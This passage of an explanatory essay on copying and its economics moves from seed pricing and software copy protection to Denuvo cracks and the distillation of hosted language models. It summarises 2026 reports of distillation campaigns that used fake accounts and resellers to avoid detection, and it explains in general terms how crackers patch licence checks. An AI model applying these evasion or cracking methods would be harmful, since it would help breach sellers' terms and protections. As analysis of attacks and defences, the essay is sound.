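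Lence and colleagues put the actual mark-up on American hybrid corn well below both levels. Pioneer's accounts for 1996 show seed selling at $75 a unit and costing $46 to produce, a mark-up of 0.63. The mark-up at its rival DeKalb was about 0.4. Terminator seed, whose offspring are sterile, would allow a mark-up of 4.7, at which farmers would do equally well with their old seed. Since sterility never expires, farmers and consumers together would gain nothing, but seed companies would gain enough to leave society slightly better off than with no new variety.

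The best mark-up hardly changed when they varied how strongly farmers and consumers respond to prices. It depended much more on how productive research is. A level of 0.6 would be best only if research spending were less than half as effective as they assumed, which they considered unrealistic.

The conclusion about corn also depends on what seed costs to produce. Lewontin's figures for 1986, when seed corn sold for about five times its production cost, imply a mark-up of 4, far above the best level. Three of the five people who wrote the simulation study worked for Pioneer, which had an interest in the result. Their model considers only one improvement, so it leaves out the harm patents can do by keeping other breeders from building on a variety. It also leaves out public research, although they say crops like wheat need it because private breeders can collect so little.

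### Seed prices and fewer sellers

American seed prices rose by an average of 270% between 1990 and 2020, while crop prices rose by 56%, according to MacDonald, Dong and Fuglie (2023), in *Concentration and Competition in U.S. Agribusiness*. Seed prices for corn, soybeans and cotton, which farmers now grow mostly from genetically modified seed, rose by 463%. The average is uncertain, because a shorter article by Fuglie and MacDonald gives it as 170% in its summary and 270% in its text, but both figures are far above the rise in crop prices.

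Over the same period a few companies came to dominate the market for these crops, largely by buying competitors.

| Crop | Two largest sellers' share, 2000–03 | Two largest sellers' share, 2018–20 | Yearly seed sales, 2000–03 | Yearly seed sales, 2018–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 47% | 72% | $2.1 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Soybeans | 42% | 66% | $1.5 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Cotton | 83% | 66% | $0.6 billion | $1.0 billion |

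The two largest cotton seed sellers lost market share to smaller rivals, but four companies still sold 94% of cotton seed. Monsanto's influence extended beyond its own seed sales because it licensed its genes to other companies. In 2009, seed with its traits was planted on 95% of soybean land and 81% of corn land.

Patents contributed to these mergers, because companies that owned valuable genes wanted good varieties to put them in and dealers to sell the seed. It is hard to say how much of the price rise came from reduced competition. MacDonald and colleagues call the evidence mixed, and cite a 2018 OECD study that found no significant link between concentration and seed prices for field crops. Prices may also have risen because better seed costs more to develop and farmers will pay more for it. They rose similarly when hybrid corn replaced older varieties in the 1940s and 1950s.

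The seven largest seed companies raised their spending on crop research from under $2 billion in 1990 to over $7 billion in 2014, staying at about 10% of their sales of seed and farm chemicals. New products also replaced old ones faster, with a new corn hybrid staying on the market for four or five years in 1997 but less than three by 2009. Genetic engineering opened up new research in the same years, so its effect and that of patents cannot be separated in these figures. Moscona's comparison does separate them, for the decade before genetically engineered crops spread.

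MacDonald and colleagues also cite an estimate that the modified genes in corn and soybeans added more than $5 billion a year to the American economy, of which seed companies collected 56% and farmers kept 44%.

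## Software: copy protection, piracy and the move to subscriptions

Because seed takes a season to multiply, even a breeder with no legal protection can sell it at a good price for a year. Software can be copied in minutes, and this became a problem for software companies almost as soon as hobbyists could buy a computer. In 1975 MITS began selling the Altair 8800, a computer kit that cost $397, and Bill Gates, Paul Allen and Monte Davidoff wrote a version of the programming language BASIC for it. In *An Open Letter to Hobbyists* (1976), Gates wrote that they had spent two months on the first version and most of the next year improving it, using more than $40,000 worth of computer time. He reported that fewer than one Altair owner in ten had bought it, and that royalties from hobbyists came to less than $2 for each hour of work.

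The program came on paper tape, and each position either had a hole or did not. A machine could read the tape and punch another with the same pattern, because it read even a slightly ragged hole as a hole. Copying a music cassette adds a little noise each time, but a program copied a hundred times in succession works as well as the original. Dan Sokol, a member of the Homebrew Computer Club in California, made dozens of copies of the BASIC tape and gave them away at a meeting, on condition that anyone who took one brought back two.

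Gates asked hobbyists, "Who can afford to do professional work for nothing?" Microsoft soon licensed BASIC to computer makers, which were easier to charge. They built it into their machines, so owners paid for it as part of the hardware price.

### How copy protection works

A computer has to read a program to run it, so a customer who can run a program has everything needed to copy it. Copy protection makes the program check for something else that is harder to copy.

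In the 1980s software sellers put deliberate faults on their floppy disks. Ordinary copying software skipped or corrected the faults, and the sellers' programs would not run without them. Other companies then sold copying software that reproduced the faults.

A serial key is a code that the buyer types in and the program checks against a secret rule. Customers can share keys, and a programmer who works out the rule can write a key generator, which produces as many valid keys as anyone wants. Sellers responded with digitally signed keys, which any copy of the program can check but only the seller can create. Key generators stopped working, but customers could still share keys.

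A dongle is a small device that plugs into the computer. The program sends it a number and stops unless it gets the right reply. Crackers (people who break copy protection) wrote software that imitated the replies, so some sellers stored part of the program inside the device. Each one costs money to make and ship, so dongles suit programs that sell for thousands of dollars.

With online activation, the program sends the key and a description of the computer to the seller's server, which refuses to unlock the program once too many computers have used the same key. Microsoft added activation to Windows with Windows XP in 2001. The company exempted large organisations, and one of their keys leaked onto the internet before XP went on sale.

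Most of these checks end in an instruction that lets the program continue if the test succeeds and stops it if the test fails. A cracker finds that instruction and changes it so the program always continues. Sellers can hide hundreds of checks and scramble the code around them, which may take a cracker months to undo. But the program has to run on a computer the cracker controls, and only one cracker has to succeed, because the altered copy then spreads like any other file.

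Seed saved from a hybrid crop is worse than new seed, but a cracked program can be more convenient than the one on sale because its copy-protection checks have been removed. Businesses in the 1980s resented having to put the original floppy disk in the drive to start a program that was already on their hard disk. By the end of the decade Microsoft, Lotus and other large sellers of office software had stopped copy-protecting their disks.

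### When copying can help the seller

People who use a program want to exchange files and advice with others who know it, so each user makes the program more valuable to the rest. Economists call this a network effect, and people with unpaid copies contribute to it too. Conner and Rumelt (1991), in *Software Piracy*, showed that when there is a network effect, a seller can earn more by leaving its program unprotected, and may also charge less for it. They found that without the network effect, the seller does better with protection.

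Suppose 100 firms and 300 students could use a word processor. Each firm values it at $100 plus 50 cents for every user, and a student will pay no more than $10. If nobody can copy it, the seller does best to charge $150 and sell only to the firms, which brings in $15,000. If the students copy it, the program has 400 users, each firm will pay $300, and the seller collects $30,000. Even if 49 of the firms copied it too, the seller would collect $15,300 from the other 51, slightly more than if nobody could copy it.

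The economist Lisa Takeyama reached a similar result in 1994, and found that copying could leave both the seller and customers better off. In 1997 Takeyama added an argument that does not depend on a network effect. If the people who value a program least have already copied it, the seller has nothing to gain from cutting its price later, so the other customers, unlike the buyers in Coase's example, have no reason to wait for a price cut.

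Students who copy a program may also bring in sales later. If a graduate's employer buys the program for $300 in five years, that sale is worth $177 today to a seller who values next year's dollar at 90 cents. The seller earns more by letting students copy than by charging them $10 if at least one in 17 brings in such a sale. Gates had come to share this view by 1998, when he said of Chinese computer users that "as long as they're going to steal it, we want them to steal ours".

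Givon, Mahajan and Muller estimated in 1995 that word of mouth from pirates had led to about 80% of British sales of spreadsheets and word processors. They fitted a model of word of mouth to sales data, so the estimate depends on the model's assumption that pirates influence potential buyers much as paying users do.

These arguments fail if the paying customers can copy as easily as everyone else. Suppose a firm that copies the word processor expects to lose $40 from the lack of support and the risk of a lawsuit. The firm will then pay at most $40 for a legal copy, and the seller will collect $4,000 instead of the $15,000 it would get with perfect protection.

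If the seller can tell its customers apart, charging some of them less is also a better way to build a network than tolerating piracy. With a $10 student edition, the word processor would have the same 400 users and bring in $33,000. The network effect is therefore mainly a reason to offer some people cheap or free copies, and open-source developers go further by letting everyone copy. Piracy helps the seller most when it cannot separate students from firms but the firms pay anyway.

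Single-player games get little of this benefit, because other players add little to their value and nobody needs them at work ten years later. Their publishers also have only a short time to sell them.

### What a crack costs a game publisher

Many large publishers protect their PC games with Denuvo, a system that scrambles parts of the game's code and ties them to a licence for one computer. To measure how much revenue piracy costs, William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina studied 86 Denuvo games that went on sale on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022.

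Publishers rarely reveal weekly sales, so Volckmann estimated changes in sales from the number of new user reviews on Steam and, for single-player games, the average number of people playing, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. Both figures count Steam customers, so people playing pirated copies should have little direct effect on them.

Volckmann then compared cracked games with games of the same age that had not been cracked. This comparison would be misleading if crackers targeted the best-selling games first, or games whose sales were already fading, but he found no such patterns. According to TechSpot, popularity, price, genre and style of play did not predict how soon a game would be cracked. The timing was therefore close to random, so the difference in sales can reasonably be attributed to the crack.

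A game lost about 19% of its revenue in each week that a crack was available. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) reports that the effect on total revenue depended on when the crack appeared. The last column applies these percentages to a game that would have earned $50 million without a crack.

| When crackers broke the protection | Share of total revenue lost | Loss on a $50 million game |
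|---|---|---|
| Release week | About 20% | $10 million |
| Six weeks after release | About 5% | $2.5 million |
| Twelve weeks after release | Nearly zero | Almost nothing |

The loss shrinks mainly because there are fewer sales left to lose. If a crack takes 19% of the revenue still to come, a 5% loss of total revenue from a crack at six weeks implies that about a quarter of the game's revenue was still to come at that point. By week twelve, hardly any was left. Denuvo therefore helps publishers by delaying a crack, and they need a delay of only about three months.

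Denuvo copy protection protected an average of 15% of total revenue across the games in the study, with a median of 20%, according to heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long*. Volckmann saw little reason to keep it for more than three months, because it can cause technical problems and many players dislike it. Ubisoft, EA and other publishers eventually remove it, though KitGuru notes that most take around a year.

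Every game in the sample had Denuvo, so the study measures what a publisher loses when the protection fails, but cannot measure sales lost because customers avoid games with Denuvo. The 86 games also came from publishers who thought protection worth paying for, and a little-known game may lose less to piracy, or even gain from the publicity.

### Why counting copies overstates the loss

Protection companies and trade associations have usually published much larger estimates of losses, because they multiply the number of unlicensed copies by the price. The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, valued the unlicensed software installed in 2011 at $63.4 billion. Earlier editions of its report called the equivalent figure a loss.

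Many people who copy a program would not have bought it. JIPEL, a New York University law journal, reports that Sports Interactive, which makes the Football Manager games, estimated that 1.7% of its illegal downloads would otherwise have been sales, worth about $3.7 million. Counting every download as a lost sale would have put the loss at nearly $220 million.

The same problem affects a count by Irdeto, which owns Denuvo. DSOGaming reported that Irdeto found 355,000 illegal downloads of a major sports game in two weeks. If every download were a lost $60 sale, the loss would be $21 million. At Sports Interactive's rate, it would be about $360,000.

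Volckmann's result allows a rough check on that rate. In 2012 the head of Ubisoft said that 93 to 95% of the people playing its PC games had not paid. Suppose a game would have had 100 buyers, and piracy cuts this to 80. If those 80 are 5 to 7% of all players, about 1,060 to 1,520 people have pirated copies. The 20 lost sales are then 1.3 to 1.9% of the pirated copies, close to Sports Interactive's 1.7%. The agreement may be partly luck, because the piracy rate comes from an executive's remark. PC Gamer reported that Anders Drachen of Aalborg University, who tracked 12.6 million people sharing games through BitTorrent over three months in 2010 and 2011, concluded that earlier reports of game piracy were too high. If fewer people pirated games than Ubisoft thought, the lost sales would be a larger percentage of the pirated copies.

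A European Commission study estimated that copying raises game sales, but JIPEL points out that the estimate had a 45% margin of error. Volckmann's estimate is more convincing for new games from large publishers, because it compares similar games with and without a crack rather than asking people what they would have bought.

### Bakewell's rams

Customers who hold a program can eventually copy it, so a seller may prefer to keep the program and charge for its use. The English livestock breeder Robert Bakewell did much the same with sheep in the eighteenth century. He bred a fast-growing type, the Dishley or New Leicester, in Leicestershire. Around 1760 he was selling sheep for two or three guineas each (a guinea was 21 shillings), according to the biographical dictionary entry *Bakewell, Robert*. He then began renting out rams by the season, at first for a guinea or less. By 1770 a season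 with one of his rams could cost 25 guineas, and the best later fetched 400.

A farmer who bought a ram could breed from it for years and lend it to neighbours, but one who hired a Dishley ram kept only a season's lambs, which were half Dishley. Mating the female lambs, once grown, with another Dishley ram produced lambs that were three-quarters Dishley, and the next generation was seven-eighths, so a farmer improving a flock this way had to hire rams repeatedly. Wood, in *The Sheep Breeders' View of Heredity*, calls this technique grading up and notes that farmers already used it with other breeds.

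Anyone who wanted to breed pure Dishley sheep also needed Dishley ewes. Bakewell slaughtered his rejected animals on his own farm instead of sending them to market. In 1783 he and his fellow breeders formed the Dishley Society, which later forbade members to sell a ewe for less than ten guineas unless the buyer meant to kill it. The University of Nottingham's *Agricultural Societies* uses the society's notebook to show that members also had to keep the society's business secret.

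Letting rams also allowed Bakewell to see how each ram's lambs turned out on many farms with many kinds of ewe, and to choose his own breeding stock accordingly. The fees rose partly because the sheep got better and more famous, so they do not measure how much he gained from letting instead of selling. His control was incomplete, since farmers crossed his sheep into almost every British breed.

### Subscriptions and hosted software

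Adobe, which makes the image editor Photoshop, moved from selling copies of its software to renting them between 2012 and 2013. Its full set of design programs cost $2,599 to buy. In 2012 Adobe also began offering the set for $50 a month with a one-year commitment, or $75 for a single month. In May 2013 it announced that it would develop no more versions for outright sale.

Adobe's move to subscriptions reduced its revenue and profit at first, because a new subscriber with a one-year commitment paid only $600 in the first year. Its annual reports show revenue falling from $4.40 billion in 2012 to $4.06 billion in 2013, and profit from $833 million to $290 million. By 2016 revenue had reached $5.85 billion, with 78% of it from subscriptions, and in 2024 it was $21.5 billion.

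Adobe's subscription did not stop copying, because the programs still ran on customers' own computers, and crackers broke the new Photoshop within days. But someone who needed the programs for a month could now pay $75 instead of pirating them, whereas a legal copy had previously cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Subscribers also could not skip upgrades, which owners of older versions had often done. Adobe's market grew over these years and it bought other companies, so it is impossible to tell from its accounts how much of the extra revenue came from former pirates.

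Hosted access prevents copying more effectively than a subscription to an installed program, because the customer has no program file to crack. Google Docs works this way, and Adobe runs some of its newer features on its servers. With hosting, the seller, rather than the customer, pays for the computing each use requires. Customers have to trust the seller with their files, and they lose the program when they stop paying.

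Hosted access protects a program well against copying. A competitor can still write another program that does the same job, but for most of the history of software that took so much skilled work that few people tried it with a large product.

### Rebuilding programs with AI

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into the instructions that a computer runs. Companies usually sell only the instructions. In matching decompilation, volunteers write new source code for an old game until it compiles to exactly the same instructions as the original. They can then use that code to repair the game, change it or adapt it to run on another machine.

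Decompiling a game of moderate size used to take a group of volunteers years. On 15 October 2026 the website decomp.dev, which tracked their progress, announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. According to the site's anonymous administrator, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra follow complex directions much better and write more natural code (Koebler 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). Decompilation suits AI because a computer can automatically check each attempt against the original, so a model can keep trying until every instruction matches.

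These rebuilt games do not necessarily reduce the publisher's sales. Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* notes that the volunteers' projects leave out a game's copyrighted parts and require players to supply their own legal copy. But the same skills should weaken copy protection, since a cracker who can turn a program back into readable code can find its checks more easily.

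People are also using AI to imitate programs without seeing their code. Koebler describes mostly functional clones of Adobe's design programs and Microsoft Office that appeared within a few days in October 2026. Koebler also cites small game developers who say that others regularly clone their work this way. Keeping the code on a server does not prevent this, since customers still see what the program does. Mike Nolan, who studies the politics of open-source software, told Koebler that software engineers keep saying that software as a service (selling hosted access) is dying as a business.

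That is only what engineers expect, and the large companies still have advantages that a clone lacks. A firm that leaves Office needs to know that its old documents will open correctly and that its customers can read the new ones. The network effect that once made pirated copies useful to Microsoft now makes it harder for a clone to replace Office.

Games have less of this protection, and they earn nearly all their money in about twelve weeks. Rebuilding a game by hand took far longer. Denuvo cannot delay a clone made by watching a game run, because the clone contains none of the protected code. The publisher's lead time then depends on how long AI tools take to produce a version that players will accept.

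## Distillation: learning a model's abilities from its answers

A competitor that cannot get a hosted model's weights can still try to rebuild the model by distillation, training its own model (the student) on answers from the hosted one (the teacher). Companies first used the technique on their own models, to make smaller versions that cost less to run.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

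Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They worked at Google and wanted to serve many users without running the largest, most accurate models for each one, so they trained a large model and then trained a small one to behave like it.

A model that recognises pictures gives every possible label a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the large model scores a photograph of a BMW at 10 for "BMW", 3 for "garbage truck" and −2 for "carrot". If zᵢ is the score of label i, its probability is

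qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. The model then gives BMW 99.91%, garbage truck 0.09% and carrot 0.0006%. The two small numbers are worth learning from, because they show that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than like a carrot, but they are too small to have much effect on the student's training. Raising T to 5 changes the probabilities to 75%, 18% and 7%.

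The student trains on the same picture at the same temperature, to bring its own probabilities close to the teacher's. If the correct label is known, training minimises a sum of two terms:

loss = −w T² Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ − (1 − w) log r

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for label i at temperature T, r is the student's probability for the correct label at a temperature of 1, and w is the weight on matching the teacher's probabilities. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with w well above a half. The first term's effect on the student's scores shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T², and the factor T² compensates for this. Without it, the effect would be about 400 times weaker at a temperature of 20 than at a temperature of 1.

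The first term is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. For the BMW, leaving out w and T², it is 0.71 for a student that matches the teacher. It is 0.83 for a student that gives the BMW the same probability but swaps the probabilities of the garbage truck and the carrot. The second term, the ordinary training loss on the correct label, is the same for both students.

Hinton and colleagues tried this on pictures of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test pictures. A smaller one made 146 when trained in the ordinary way, and 74 when it also learned to match the large one's probabilities. They then removed every picture of a 3 from the smaller network's training data. After they corrected its tendency to guess 3 too rarely, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network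 gave to 3 for pictures of other digits.

### When only the text is visible

A language model's labels are tokens, and a customer of a hosted model normally sees only the tokens the model picked, not the probabilities behind them. Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the Allen Institute for AI's open Olmo models, points out in his newsletter Interconnects, in the article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, that Hinton's method is therefore impossible through a hosted service, and that "synthetic data" would be a better name for what people now call distillation.

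The student instead trains to predict the teacher's text, as it would any other text. For each token the loss is −log q, where q is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher picked. This teaches less per token, because if the teacher gave one word a 70% probability and another 30%, a single answer shows only one of them. A customer would have to ask the same question many times to estimate the probabilities at that one position.

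The simplest way to use a teacher model is to collect its answers. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described having OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese. They then refined and scored the responses and trained smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on them. Reuters found the paper while reviewing more than 300 Chinese documents, and AsiaOne published the Reuters report as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

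A final answer shows little about how to reach it, so developers prefer to train on reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. *The Distillation Game* (2026) compares training on answers with training on traces, using Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model. Before this training, the model got 1% of school arithmetic problems right. Training on questions and final answers raised this to 3%, and training on traces from a commercial Google, Anthropic or OpenAI model raised it to between 52% and 55%, depending on the source. Part of the gain probably came from learning to set out an answer in the expected form, since 1% is very low for a model of that size. On harder competition-style problems, answers alone raised the score from 1% to 11%, and traces only to between 12% and 16%.

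*DistillGuard* (2026) examines the same question from the seller's side. The experiment altered a teacher's output in nine ways meant to make it less useful for training students, then tested the resulting students on three benchmarks. The only large effect among the 27 results came from leaving out the reasoning traces, which cut the effectiveness of distillation on maths problems to 46% of its normal level. The teacher and student were both Qwen models and the copier made no attempt to get round the defences, so the results could differ for other pairs or for a copier who tried. Many American companies now hide their models' traces.

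A teacher model can also write the problems a student trains on. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. This needs a large supply of varied problems whose solutions a computer can check. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, writes that finding good problems is now often the hardest part of building a training set. The student benefits from the teacher's skill at inventing useful tasks without copying any of its answers.

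The teacher can instead grade the student's own attempts. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that this is worth doing when answers are hard to check. Any program can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether someone has converted a large program into another programming language with every feature intact.

Companies also use strong models to remove errors and duplicates from training data, which makes it hard to decide what counts as distillation. Lambert's Interconnects article *The distillation panic* gives the example of a small model that converts PDF files into clean text. Its makers might train it on examples produced by a GPT model, use it to prepare a large body of text, and then train a new model on that text. Lambert asks whether the new model is distilled from GPT.

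### What a student still needs

DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is the best public illustration of what answers alone can transfer. DeepSeek trained Qwen models of several sizes on R1's reasoning traces. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, compares their scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH and the harder AIME, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

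| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of the teacher's score on MATH but little more than a third of it on AIME. On GPQA it scored 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on questions with four options. Even the largest student, which uses nearly as many weights per token as the teacher, scored nine points below the teacher on GPQA.

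All these students were already capable models before distillation, because Alibaba had pre-trained them on a vast quantity of text. Distillation added about 800,000 examples of some 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. That is enough to teach a model to reason at length about things it knows, but not to give it much new knowledge. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's small "mini" models, distilled from larger ones, often do worse at tasks that depend on recalling facts.

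A student trained only on its teacher's text will also, sooner or later, make a mistake that the teacher would not have made, and it has no examples of how to recover. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning, in which the student practises on its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing in reinforcement learning, and Lambert explains in Interconnects that a developer cannot buy them from another company's model. A company that distils therefore still needs many chips, and engineers who can run this stage.

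The strongest model available is not always the best teacher. Researchers have often found that adding a good model's outputs to the training data made the student worse. According to Lambert, the groups that publish their reasoning data had great difficulty switching to the strongest models as teachers, and often found that a smaller one worked best.

Anyone with the teacher's weights can use a better method, on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer and the teacher's probabilities correct it at every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives one score for the whole attempt. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) cites a developer's report that this took about a tenth of the computing of reinforcement learning and gave better results. Because the method needs the teacher's probabilities, it works with a company's own models or with open weights, but not through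 an ordinary hosted service.

Even this method may help strong students less than weak ones. In *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026), on-policy distillation raised a very small Qwen model's score on school arithmetic from 43.6% to 48.2%, and another small model's score on MATH from 67% to 74%. The same procedure did not improve a more competent student on hard AIME problems, even after the experimenters varied the model sizes and training software. They caution that the weak and strong students also differed in model family and test, so the experiments do not isolate the cause. If the pattern is general, distillation most helps developers who are far behind.

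### The reported campaigns

Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using their models' answers to build competing models. American agencies and companies call distillation that breaks such terms "adversarial distillation" or a "distillation attack".

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) breaks down the 16 million exchanges with Claude that led the company in February to accuse three Chinese developers of distillation. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, mostly about programming and using software tools. Moonshot AI accounted for 3.4 million on similar subjects, along with data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek accounted for only 150,000, but they included requests to grade answers against a list of criteria and to write out the reasoning behind finished answers.

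Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It reported that the companies had reached the model through resellers and spread their requests over many accounts so that no single one stood out. It traced the accounts through network addresses and the data attached to each request, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic spotted MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

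Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had made nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April through 25,000 fake accounts. Anthropic later attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. These peaked at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. The two periods overlap, so the totals cannot be added together.

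On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory on distillation. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the allegations against each company. For example, the agencies allege that DeepSeek had drawn on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024, and that Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026.

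The agencies were more careful about the Chinese state's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's development in AI. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's request for comment.

The agencies listed Anthropic's Fable 5 among 18 American models that Moonshot had distilled for its Kimi K2 and K3 models, but Fable 5's role is open to doubt. Lambert had argued the month before that it came out too late to influence K3 much, though it could help later models. Moonshot may have collected answers from Fable 5 without having time to make much use of them.

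### What the answers cost

Anthropic counted exchanges, but the price of using a model depends on the number of tokens. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. The table prices this and other quantities of text at an assumed $15 per million tokens. The last row applies Lambert's assumed range of tokens per exchange to the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba.

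| Text | Tokens | Cost at $15 per million |
|---|---|---|
| Traces that trained the Qwen students of DeepSeek-R1 | 4 billion | $60,000 |
| One fine-tuning set for the open model Olmo 3 | 20 billion | $300,000 |
| Exchanges attributed to MiniMax and Moonshot | 150–400 billion | $2.25–6 million |
| Exchanges attributed to Alibaba, May to July 2026 | 1.5–3.8 trillion | $23–57 million |

The cost is proportional to the price, so every figure would double at $30 per million tokens. Sellers usually charge less for the text a customer sends than for the text the model writes, so the true figures would be lower.

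The answers would have cost MiniMax and Moonshot no more than 2% of a $300 million first-copy cost, but the companies did not necessarily save the other 98%, because distillation still requires computing. If distillation let a company reach the same ability with a quarter of the computing, it would spend $75 million on computing and up to $6 million on answers.

US agencies object that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the data the company extracted from other models. By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude would have added at most $56,000. The agencies also accuse DeepSeek of using several other companies' models, so the missing amount could be larger, but it would take an enormous number of exchanges to raise the total much.

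Buying answers can appeal to a company that has money but cannot get chips. In effect, it rents the teacher's computing power and can pay as it goes instead of committing to a large cluster. American restrictions on chip sales make this more attractive in China. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query, since a company can keep the answer and train on it as often as it likes.

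Journal publishers could charge libraries more than they charged scholars, but a distiller pays the same $15 as a customer who wants help with a spreadsheet. The answers may be worth far more to the distiller, and selling them to it may reduce the seller's lead. Raising the price for everyone to reflect this would drive away ordinary customers, so sellers that cannot charge distillers more have to find and exclude them.

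### How much distillation adds

A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

CNAS argues mainly from the companies' behaviour. They compete fiercely with one another and went to great trouble to reach American models, which would be "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation were not worthwhile. This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show that distillation improves models much. If the answers cost MiniMax and Moonshot a few million dollars, even a slight improvement would have justified buying them. A company might also switch to a new Claude model within a day simply because switching costs almost nothing.

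CNAS adds that some Chinese researchers have admitted to this dependence. Wang Xiang of Fudan University called on Chinese companies to stop relying on shortcuts. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reaches a similar conclusion from Chinese papers published between 2024 and 2026, and describes American models' reasoning as what developers most want to copy. Such papers are good evidence that distillation is widespread but weaker evidence of its effect on the leading models, since a company's researchers can publish on distillation even if its best model doesn't depend on it.

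The third argument in the CNAS paper is that China has few firms that pay experts to write training data, as Scale AI does in the United States, so Chinese developers may be getting this material from American models. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, accepts much of this but draws the opposite conclusion. According to the post, American laboratories learn from paid experts and Chinese laboratories learn from American models because that is cheaper, but China has plenty of experts and could build the same industry if it had to. The two views are compatible if Chinese developers save money and time through distillation now but could do without it later.

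The Zyphra researcher and Lambert both argue that distillation matters mostly at the start of the later stages of training, when it gives a model its first examples of good reasoning, and that reinforcement learning then produces most of the improvement. DeepSeek showed that a model can learn without those examples by training a version of R1 with reinforcement learning alone, though that was less efficient and the results were slightly odd. Lambert thinks distillation's contribution is shrinking as developers use more reinforcement learning. He expects distillation to be most useful when a developer enters a new field where American models are far ahead, such as advanced physics problems.

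Lambert also doubts that using American models as graders has made much difference. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were enough for a small experiment at most, but wrote that the much larger number collected by MiniMax and Moonshot could meaningfully improve the later stages of training. Lambert wrote this before Anthropic reported 151 million exchanges by Alibaba.

The people making these arguments have interests in the outcome. Anthropic sells the model that others are copying, and supports the chip restrictions that it says distillation undermines. Lambert's Olmo models and Zyphra's models use distillation, as do many American companies. In a court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI, a lawyer asked Musk whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, and Musk answered "Partly". Nvidia's recent Nemotron models learned in large part from Chinese open-weight models,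 according to Interconnects.

Epoch AI estimated that distilling R1 into Qwen models cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given GPQA score several-fold, and at least a hundredfold for MATH. The gap suggests that the larger figure reflects MATH more than general ability. Broader sets of tests also pointed to a several-fold reduction. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so sixfold is an upper limit on the reduction from distillation.

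Epoch AI makes what it calls a weak guess that distillation narrows a tenfold disadvantage in computing by several times without closing it. This seems to be the best available estimate. It suggests that distillation is more valuable than Lambert's description of a useful first step might imply, but it does not support the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of how these companies build models. The 2026 experiments fit the estimate loosely, with large gains for weak student models on easy tests and smaller gains, or none, elsewhere. They used models far smaller than those of the leading companies, and the effect may differ at full scale.

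### Why a narrowing gap proves no cause

A smaller gap between Chinese and American models would not settle the dispute, because while distilling, Chinese companies have also been improving their algorithms, obtaining more chips, hiring good researchers and learning from published research. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, and knowing that the idea worked may have helped them as much as any copied answers.

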